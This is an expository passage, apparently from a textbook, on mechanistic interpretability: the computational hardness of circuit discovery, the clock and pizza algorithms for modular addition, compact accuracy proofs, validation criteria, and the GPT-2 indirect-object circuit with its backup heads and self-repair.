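A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which connections to keep, and a computer can try them all. A network with ten neurons in each hidden layer has 130 connections and about 10³⁹ possible choices.

A clever method might avoid trying every choice, as programs often do when they compare two netlists. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out which questions a fast method could answer in principle. They studied plain layered networks and treated a circuit as a set of neurons. A circuit is *sufficient* if it reproduces the network's output by itself. The table gives some of their results, using the classes NP and coNP from the discussion of netlists. A problem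 is *NP-hard* or *coNP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in that class, and *#P* is the corresponding class for counting solutions.

| Question about a network | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Complete for a class above NP |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
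| Can ablating at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying the activations of at most k neurons from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do at most k neurons include one from every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Can we find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit? | Fast | Open |
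| Which neurons respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Fast | Open |

If P does not equal NP, none of the hard questions has a method that is fast in every case. The question in the first row is harder when asked about all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit would mean comparing it with the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on one set of examples and fail on others. The second row means we generally cannot count the rival explanations. The fifth row describes a hitting set of the kind Reiter used for faults. Its neurons would be particularly informative, because removing them breaks every sufficient circuit, including any backup.

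Finding a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest is also hard. The problem remains hard even for networks with few layers, though this result assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns which hard problems become manageable when some feature of them, such as the number of layers, stays small.

The quasi-minimal circuit is the useful exception. To find one, a program can remove neurons until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works, and we know it needs the neuron that was put back. The other neurons may be superfluous, as v₂ to v₅ were in the toy example. ACDC, the program that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, also goes through the pieces one at a time and removes those that make little difference. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this kind of program is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits and unlikely to find minimal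 ones. This would explain why published circuits often contain unnecessary parts.

Another exception is the question about losing any k neurons from a small group, which is manageable for a given input however large the surrounding network is. Yavuz could test 12 neurons exhaustively for the same reason. Researchers can also translate the NP-complete questions about given inputs into SAT and use the solvers that engineers use on chips.

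All these results concern the worst case, so trained networks might have some regularity that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise.

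## Small transformers that do arithmetic and logic

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a network with hundreds of neurons, but if its task is mathematical, we at least know the right answers and some methods that would produce them. Researchers have therefore analyzed the parts of several such networks in great detail. Most of these networks are *transformers*, the kind behind current language models.

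### How a transformer works

A transformer takes a sequence of *tokens*, such as words or numerals. For each position in the sequence, it keeps a list of numbers. This list starts out as the token's *embedding*, which is set during training. Each layer then adds to the numbers in these lists in two steps.

In the first step, *attention heads* carry information between positions. A head working on the last position uses the lists to compute a score for each position, and turns the scores into weights:

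weight of position j = e^(score of j) ÷ (the sum of e^(score) over all positions)

The weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 1 and 3 give weights of about 12% and 88%. The head then takes a weighted average of information from all the positions and adds it to the list at the last position. Researchers say the head *attends* to the positions with large weights.

In the second step, neurons like those in the XOR network work on each position separately. After the final layer, the list at the last position gives a score, or *logit*, to every possible next token, and the token with the highest score is the answer.

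These formulas are the component laws. The connections between positions vary in strength with the input, but the formula for the weights determines how they vary, so a derivation can include them.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps round, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 5 gives 3 because we subtract 12 from 15. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. Its input was two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign.

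The training program used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. The network soon got those right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it memorised the training pairs first and gradually built up a general method, well before its answers to new pairs improved.

They explained the method by ascribing a function to each stage:

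1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. This places each number on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the *frequency*.
2. The heads and neurons combine these values to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

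A cosine is largest when its angle is 0, so the score peaks when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 and 5 are at 300° and 150°. Their cosines are 0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and 0.5. The second stage gives a cosine of 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0 and a sine of (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1, which is the direction 90°. The score is therefore 1 for an answer of 3, 0.87 for 2 or 4, and −1 for 9.

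With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answer, which scores 0.998. The network added up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues found that five cosines of this form account for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. Replacing those neurons with the corresponding formulas increased the network's error measure by 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores increased this measure significantly, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. The rest of the scores therefore seems to be mostly harmful noise.

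The five frequencies are hard to see in the raw weights. Nanda and colleagues found them with a *Fourier transform*, which splits a list of numbers into waves. For networks that multiply modulo 113, the same tool gave a confusing mixture of all the waves, and researchers suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the algorithm becomes clear if we first relabel each number by the power to which some fixed number must be raised to produce it. The network multiplies numbers by adding these powers. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7, the same as the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

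A language model may do modular addition differently from a network trained only for that task. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B first adds in ordinary base 10 and then converts the total. To find the month four months after October, it would add 10 and 4 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the "clock" and described another, the "pizza". They found the pizza method in networks that add modulo 59 and have constant attention weights, so both inputs always count equally.

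The pizza method starts with the same circle but averages the two points. For 10 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is in the direction 225°, halfway between 150° and 300°. Doubling this gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so the answer is again 3. The two methods give these scores:

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 10 and 5 it is only 0.26, so the right answer outscores the others by less. It is 0 for points directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. These two pairs have the same midpoint but different sums, so a single circle is not enough to distinguish them.

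When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one of its circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. How the winning score depends on the difference between the inputs is a side effect that distinguishes the two methods, as a side effect also distinguishes Cummins's two multiplying machines.

A network can make up for the pizza's weakness with a second circle of twice the frequency, on which 1 and 7 fall at the same point. Zhong and colleagues found such circles but thought they hardly affected the final answers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that the networks do use these circles. This would explain why the scores of complete pizza networks are surprisingly similar to a clock's.

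*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on whether these are two algorithms, describing both as versions of one method based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, the neurons of each frequency narrow the answer down to some regularly spaced candidates, and several frequencies together leave only one. In clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

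In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) plotted what all the neurons of one frequency receive for every pair of inputs. A network that adds angles, as a clock should, would put the points on a circle, whereas one that averages would fill a disc. They found a disc in pizza networks and also in a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, they concluded that the pure clock is possible but does not arise in practice.

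So the networks share a method if we describe it as combining several waves to single out one answer. At a finer level, "the heads multiply" and "the heads average" are incompatible descriptions. Newer evidence suggests that the heads average in both kinds of network and the neurons do the harder step. We still need to explain why the scores of Zhong's pizza example depended on a − b far more than those of the clock example did.

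### Proving accuracy from the weights

Anyone can prove how accurate Nanda's network is by running it on all 12,769 pairs. This derivation is rigorous, but it would look the same for a network that had memorised every answer. A proof that takes much less computation has to use some regularity in the weights. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this idea to connect proof with understanding.

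Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had one layer, one attention head and no neurons. On average, they were right 99.92% of the time. Gross and colleagues also checked the method on 604 more networks that read sequences of other lengths.

In these models, the attention head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, and the head copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 51 and the others are much smaller, 51 gets about 77% of the attention, so the model outputs 51.

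Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of these strategies. The last column estimates how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained and has to look up.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
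| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Check the parts in pairs | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The second proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. So if the network is right on certain simple sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on which number comes last. This keeps the proof from combining worst cases for two quantities that depend on the same number when those worst cases could not happen together.

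These guarantees hold even if the explanation behind them is wrong, because the proof, unlike an ordinary ablation, sets the unexplained parts to whatever values would do the most damage. A poor explanation therefore leads to a low guarantee. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantees were tighter for networks that matched the simplified account of attention more closely.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, apparently because they did not understand how the weights do the copying. But the shorter proofs gave looser guarantees, and none of the proofs led to a new kind of insight into the networks.

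The main obstacle was small errors without any pattern. If a proof ignores 50 terms, each of size 0.01 and equally likely to be positive or negative, they will typically add up to about 0.07, but the proof has to allow for 0.5, the total if they all had the same sign. In a network with several stages these allowances multiply, so the guarantee can fall to nothing even when the network works well. Gross and colleagues suggested that heuristic guarantees about typical cases might be more practical.

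Yip and colleagues extended the method to the neurons of pizza networks. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the neurons double the angle by trying all the inputs, which confirmed the function without explaining how the neurons perform it. Yip and colleagues noticed that the neurons of one frequency have phases φ, or starting angles, spread almost evenly round the circle, and that each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. Adding up their outputs is therefore like measuring the area under a curve with thin rectangles. With k now standing for the angle per unit, and f for the function that turns negative numbers into zero, the exact area is

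∫ f(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

This is the score the pizza method needs, apart from the factor that depends on a − b. Yip and colleagues bounded the error of the rectangles without trying every pair of inputs, so in this case a derivation shows why the ascribed function is correct.

Proofs can also help choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained this kind of network differently, and Wu and colleagues tried to turn each explanation into a proof. They built an idealised network from the explanation, calculated the margin by which it scores the right answer above the others, and put an upper limit on how much the real network's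 scores could differ. If the margin is larger than the possible difference, the real network also gives the right answer.

Neither earlier explanation gave a useful guarantee with less computation than trying every input. A new explanation combined the two and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. For the other networks, we can't tell from the low guarantee whether the explanation was wrong or too loose to prove much.

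*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test for any explanation of this kind, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. But researchers have had to write the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main bottleneck for larger models. The circuit searches of Hadad and colleagues produce their guarantees automatically, using programs that verify neural networks, though those programs still cannot handle the most advanced models well.

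### Replacing parts by their described functions

A cheaper test is to replace parts of a network with the functions ascribed to them and see what changes. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four conditions, which they call axioms. Each uses a translation from activations into the terms of the explanation, or one in the opposite direction. For every stage of the network:

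- Running the explanation from the input up to that stage gives the same state as translating the network's activations there.
- The same holds when the explanation covers only that stage and starts from the network's own previous state.
- Replacing all stages up to that point with their described functions leaves the final answer unchanged.
- Replacing only that stage also leaves the final answer unchanged.

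No real explanation will meet these conditions on every input, so Palumbo and colleagues estimate how often each one fails. Checking the stages one at a time is not enough because errors can build up. If each of ten stages independently failed on 5% of inputs, at least one stage would fail on about 40% of inputs.

They tried the conditions on a two-layer transformer trained to solve *2-SAT*, a restricted form of the satisfiability problem. Each formula joined ten clauses, such as (x OR y) and (y OR NOT z), and used up to five variables. The network had to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes all the clauses true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas.

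The network seems to solve 2-SAT by trial and error, although a fast method exists. Its first layer gathers the two halves of each clause in one place. Five variables can be assigned true or false in 32 ways, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. The output is in effect an OR of these neurons, so one strongly active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable".

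Palumbo and colleagues described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, each neuron responds if any choice on a list satisfies the formula. The more detailed description allows more complicated combinations, because certain neurons became less active when some choices satisfied the formula. The table gives upper estimates of how often each description failed.

| Stage and description | Internal state differs | Final answer changes |
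|---|---|---|
| First layer gathers clauses | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, detailed description | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, simpler description | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simpler description is worse at predicting what the neurons do, yet replacing the neurons with it changes fewer answers, so someone who checked only the outputs would choose the wrong description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match too.

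When Palumbo and colleagues translated "active" back into a neuron activation, they set it to 2, although they had counted any activation above 0.5 as active. Without this boost, up to 25% of the network's answers changed. The answers evidently depend on how active a neuron is, which the labels "active" and "inactive" leave out.

They then applied the conditions to Nanda's explanation of addition modulo 113. The explanation matched the network perfectly as long as they treated two intermediate states as equal whenever both led to the same answers. When they instead rounded the numbers in the middle stage to one decimal place, the two never matched. The explanation therefore captures everything about that stage that affects the answer, but not the exact numbers the network computes.

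### Labels from structure and labels from behaviour

The four conditions apply to a division into stages that has already been chosen. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, also ask which division to use. In their "compositional interpretability", we can label a part by its place in the structure or by what it computes when we run it, and an explanation is acceptable only if the two labels agree.

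Judging by its wiring, we would call the half adder's last gate an inverter, because both its inputs come from N1. When we run the circuit, the gate does reverse N1's output, so the label based on wiring agrees with the one based on behaviour. They would disagree if we called a gate "the carry" because of its position and then found that it computed OR. Structure alone can therefore give us a false label, but we still need it because behaviour alone may not show how the system produces it.

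Agreement is not enough by itself, since "a mathematical function" is a true label for every neuron. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require each label to contain enough detail for someone to rebuild the part's behaviour to within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the shortest description. The full cost of describing a system's behaviour is

length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

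How faithful an explanation is depends on which inputs we care about. For example, the block in c3540 that adds 6 to a decimal digit has a full table of 16 rows of four bits each, or 64 bits. The description "adds 6" is much shorter, but it is wrong for six inputs, and correcting those rows would take 24 bits plus a note of which rows they are. If only decimal digits ever reach the block, the description needs no corrections.

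Dividing a system more finely makes each part easier to describe but lengthens the description of the wiring, so Gauderis and colleagues look for the division with the shortest total description. They warn that a short description may still be hard for people to understand. Rewriting a network improves the explanation only if it shortens the description of the parts and wiring by more than it lengthens the account of how the parts relate to human concepts.

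The second of these is hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that compression will usually help anyway if successful networks rely on regularities that people can also grasp. They leave automating the search for better divisions to future work.

### Comparing two networks without explaining either

Sometimes we want to know only whether two networks work in the same way, for example so that we can study the smaller one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test for this that does not require identifying the shared method.

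First, they make variants of each network by altering parts that its behaviour does not depend on, so the variants should still use the same method. Then they compare activations, treating two sets as similar if a linear formula can convert one into the other. A variant of network A should nearly always resemble A more than network B if A and B use different methods, but only about half the time if they share a method. The score is 0 when the variants always resemble the network they were made from more than the other network, and 1 when they do so half the time.

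To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six methods for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two count to find repeats. They built a transformer for each method and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of transformers that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged 0.01, so the test also detected similarities between different methods of the same kind.

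They then compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found that the families use different circuits for this task. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If the test is right, someone could learn how the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights does the task by studying the one with 160 million.

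The test still depends on knowing which parts of a network are safe to alter. For the language models, Sun and Toneva used published circuits to identify these parts. A network can contain several circuits that all work, as the XOR networks do, so choosing a different circuit would give different variants and perhaps a different score.

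## A language model circuit for completing a sentence

Several of the experiments above asked GPT-2 to finish a sentence with the right one of two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, does this. For example, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the *indirect object* of "gave". The model scores the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name's logit is 3.56 higher, and a gap of that size makes it about 35 times as probable as the other name.

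The model has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues ascribed functions to 26 of them and sorted those 26 into seven classes. Together, these heads find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

| Class | Heads | Function in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
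| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Work at the second "John", find the first one and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Pass on the same position, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
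| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

### How patching supported these functions

Wang and colleagues mainly used *activation patching*, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different sentence, as the interchange interventions did with a neuron in the XOR network. They took the substitute outputs from sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These sentences repeat no name, so the substitute output contains nothing that would help the model choose Mary over John. If the substitution shrinks the gap between the two names, the model was using something in the head's original output.

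A patched head can affect the answer directly or through later heads. To separate these routes, Wang and colleagues introduced *path patching*, in which the substituted output reaches only a chosen destination and the other heads keep their original outputs. They worked backwards from the logits towards the input. Only five heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits, three in favour of the right name and two against it. The researchers then looked for heads that changed what those three attended to, and found the S-inhibition heads.

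Patching shows that a head matters but not what it does, so the researchers also tested each proposed function. The three name movers gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers computed each head's output as if it were attending only to a single name. That name was among the head's top five output tokens in over 95% of trials, compared with under 20% for an average head. This test is close to Broad's idea of studying a component by itself.

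For the S-inhibition heads, they asked what information the heads pass on. They patched in outputs from sentences that changed either the position of the repeated name or the name itself. The gap between the two names roughly followed a formula:

gap ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The value of t is 1 if the heads indicate the correct repeated name, 0 if they indicate an unrelated name and −1 if they indicate the other one. Position evidently matters more than the name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured gap was −3.16, so the model's output favored John about as strongly as it had favored Mary.

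If the model discards repeated names, as the explanation claims, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

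The explanation also has gaps. Wang and colleagues did not study the layers of neurons between the attention layers, although the model could not do the task when they removed all but the first of those layers. They also could not say how the S-inhibition heads find the second "John". The induction heads help to continue repeated sequences elsewhere, but here they point at a position. A head can therefore have different functions relative to different tasks, as Cummins's schema allows.

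### How faithful the circuit is

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it and measured the gap that remained. They replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This keeps the information that a name should come next but removes the information about which name. They used averages instead of zeros because later parts may rely on a head's usual output. The gap fell from 3.56 to about 3.10, so the circuit alone preserved 87% of it.

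*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) made this figure less reassuring by showing that it depends on how the test is run. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the individual connections outside the circuit, at the word positions the explanation specified, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically gave the right name a larger advantage over the wrong one than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated at every word position, or when they took the substitute outputs from single sentences instead of averages.

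The circuit's score also depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after calculating percentages. If the full model's gaps on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's gap is 2 on both, the average gaps are 2.5 and 2, so the circuit recovers 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps first, which gave the lower score in their case. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's gap was close to zero there.

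Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation method partly determines the task. The circuit only has to choose between names if we replace outputs with averages, but it also has to predict that a name comes next if we replace them with zeros. Both tests are valid, but they require different circuits, so a faithfulness score means little unless we know which test produced it.

### When one head is missing, others take over

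Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The gap fell by only 5%, when it should have collapsed. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the right name. They chose the eight heads with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. The cutoff was arbitrary, and the eight are a mixed group. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, while two attend equally to both names and copy both.

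An explanation can therefore be faithful and still leave out parts that do the same job as the ones it includes. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter test, *completeness*, which checks that the circuit and the full model still agree after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed when they removed random groups of heads or one whole class of heads. But when they searched for the combinations that produced the most disagreement, the two gaps differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original gap.

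Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup came from *dropout*, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that later layers compensated for ablated ones even in models trained without dropout. Researchers now call this *self-repair*, although nothing in the model needs to detect the damage. At least three processes can produce self-repair.

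In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to the name and copy it themselves.

The negative name movers also contribute to self-repair. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, these heads reduce its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the model might otherwise predict "love" again. In the task with two names, ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so the negative heads reduce it less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in this circuit to the two negative heads.

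The third process is arithmetic. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final list of numbers by a measure of the list's size. Removing a head tends to reduce this measure, so the division leaves the other contributions slightly larger. Suppose the right word's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.5 of that. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the division makes the rest 2% larger, the logit is 14.79, a loss of only 0.21.

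Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. They compared a head's *direct effect*, which is the amount its output adds to the right word's logit, with what happens when they ablate the head:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit drops by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across models of several sizes and families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and the model sometimes did better without the head. By their rough estimate, the division described above accounted for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

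A small ablation effect does not show that a head has no function. The name movers supply most of the answer, yet ablating them barely reduces the model's performance. Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair did only limited harm to circuit research, because it is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. A researcher who only wants to know which heads belong in a circuit will still notice those few, but heads of middling importance are easier to misjudge.

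They also noticed that the backup heads move names in ordinary text without any ablation, so the word "backup" describes their role in one kind of sentence. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads may be able to do a job such as name moving, and that the first to do it may signal to the others that the job is done. They regard this as speculative, since some other kinds of head seem to have no substitutes.

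More recent work looks for compensation in the undamaged model. Suppose one head adds 1 to a logit and a later head acts as a counterweight, subtracting 0.7 in response. Ablating the first head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the second then has nothing to respond to. The 0.7 difference comes from losing the counterweight, although it looks as if the model has repaired some of the damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this opposition is a standing feature of the intact model. In the circuit for names, all seven heads that followed the paper's rule for how effects change with ablation strength were counterweights.

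*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests for backups by comparing each head's importance before and after the main heads are removed. If we pick one of the eight backup heads and one other head at random, this method ranks the backup head higher about 94% of the time. Ablating one head at a time does so about 60% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. However, someone has to identify the main heads first, and both percentages depend on treating the eight heads that Wang and colleagues chose as the correct set of backups.

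### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Backup heads resemble an OR gate, in which either input is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison to all the connections in a circuit. The paper treats a part that receives several connections as a gate, and counts a connection as 1 if we keep it and 0 if we ablate it. An AND gate needs all its inputs. An ADDER gate adds its inputs' contributions, so losing any one of them reduces the effect. The table gives one example of each gate and lists the receiving part's effect on the model's output when we ablate different inputs.

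| Gate | Both inputs kept | First ablated | Second ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0 |

Most programs that search for circuits use *noising*. They run the model on a normal sentence and replace one connection's activation with the activation from an altered sentence. Noising reveals the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, because losing any one of them changes the output. It can miss an input of an OR gate, because the other input still produces the output. For example, ACDC drops whichever input it tests first and keeps the other.

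*Denoising* works in the opposite direction. The program runs the model on the altered sentence and restores one connection's activation from the normal sentence. Restoring one input is enough to switch on an OR gate but not an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches and classify connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. Noising detects AND and denoising detects OR for the same reason that exchanging 0 and 1 swapped the two gates in the half adder.

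The proportions depend on the search program as well as on GPT-2. In circuits of 5,000 connections for the task with two names, each type made up between 30% and 41% of the connections that ACDC found. Another program trains a weight for every connection and keeps those with the highest weights. ADDER connections made up 57% of the ones it found, because it favours connections with large individual effects. Chen and colleagues warn that their method can misclassify ADDER connections if one search keeps many more connections than the other, and that it doesn't cover other gates, such as XOR.

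OR gates nearly always joined heads to which Wang and colleagues had ascribed the same function. One S-inhibition head, for example, received input from several induction heads through an OR gate. This makes sense, since heads that pass on the same information can replace one another. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that feed an induction head. The model's final output was an ADDER of the three name movers.

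Using both searches also gave more complete circuits. The model still completed 40% of the sentences correctly after the researchers removed a 1,000-connection circuit that ACDC had found using noising alone, and 33% after they removed one of the same size found using both searches. Much of the ability evidently remained outside each circuit.

### From causal relevance to organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that are easily confused. A part is *causally relevant* if changing it changes the behaviour. Its *causal role* is the operation it performs. The *organisation* is how the parts' roles depend on one another. Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the next.

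Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between a part's relevance and its role with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the experiment overstates that region's own contribution. Self-repair in a language model can make an experiment understate a part's contribution. In both cases the measured effect combines the part's contribution with the rest of the system's response. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform and predicting which quantities should change, and how, under several interventions.

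The experiments on the S-inhibition heads come close to this. Path patching established that the heads are relevant, and changing position and name separately gave evidence about their role. There is much less evidence of this kind for the backup heads, and McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what makes them attend more to a name when the name movers are removed.

Researchers can study how parts are organised by comparing the effects of removing them separately and together. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its preparatory activity soon returned, but when they silenced both sides, it did not return before the wait ended. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Neither intervention alone would have shown this, just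 as ablating one input of an OR gate doesn't reveal the other.

All of this assumes that we have already chosen how to divide the network into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour should guide that choice, and objects to treating the study of behaviour as a rival to looking inside. A mechanism is always a mechanism for something, so researchers first need a careful description of what the model does, including unusual cases and the pattern of its mistakes. The paper holds that there is no single correct way to divide a network, and that we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the behaviour we care about.

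The name movers and their backups fit this view well. They look like two classes in the sentences that Wang and colleagues used, but Rushing and Nanda's observations of ordinary text suggest that they may be one. The choice of which behaviour to study affected the division into parts. The labels still aren't arbitrary, because whether a head copies the names it attends to doesn't depend on which class we put it in.

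### Whether large models have short explanations

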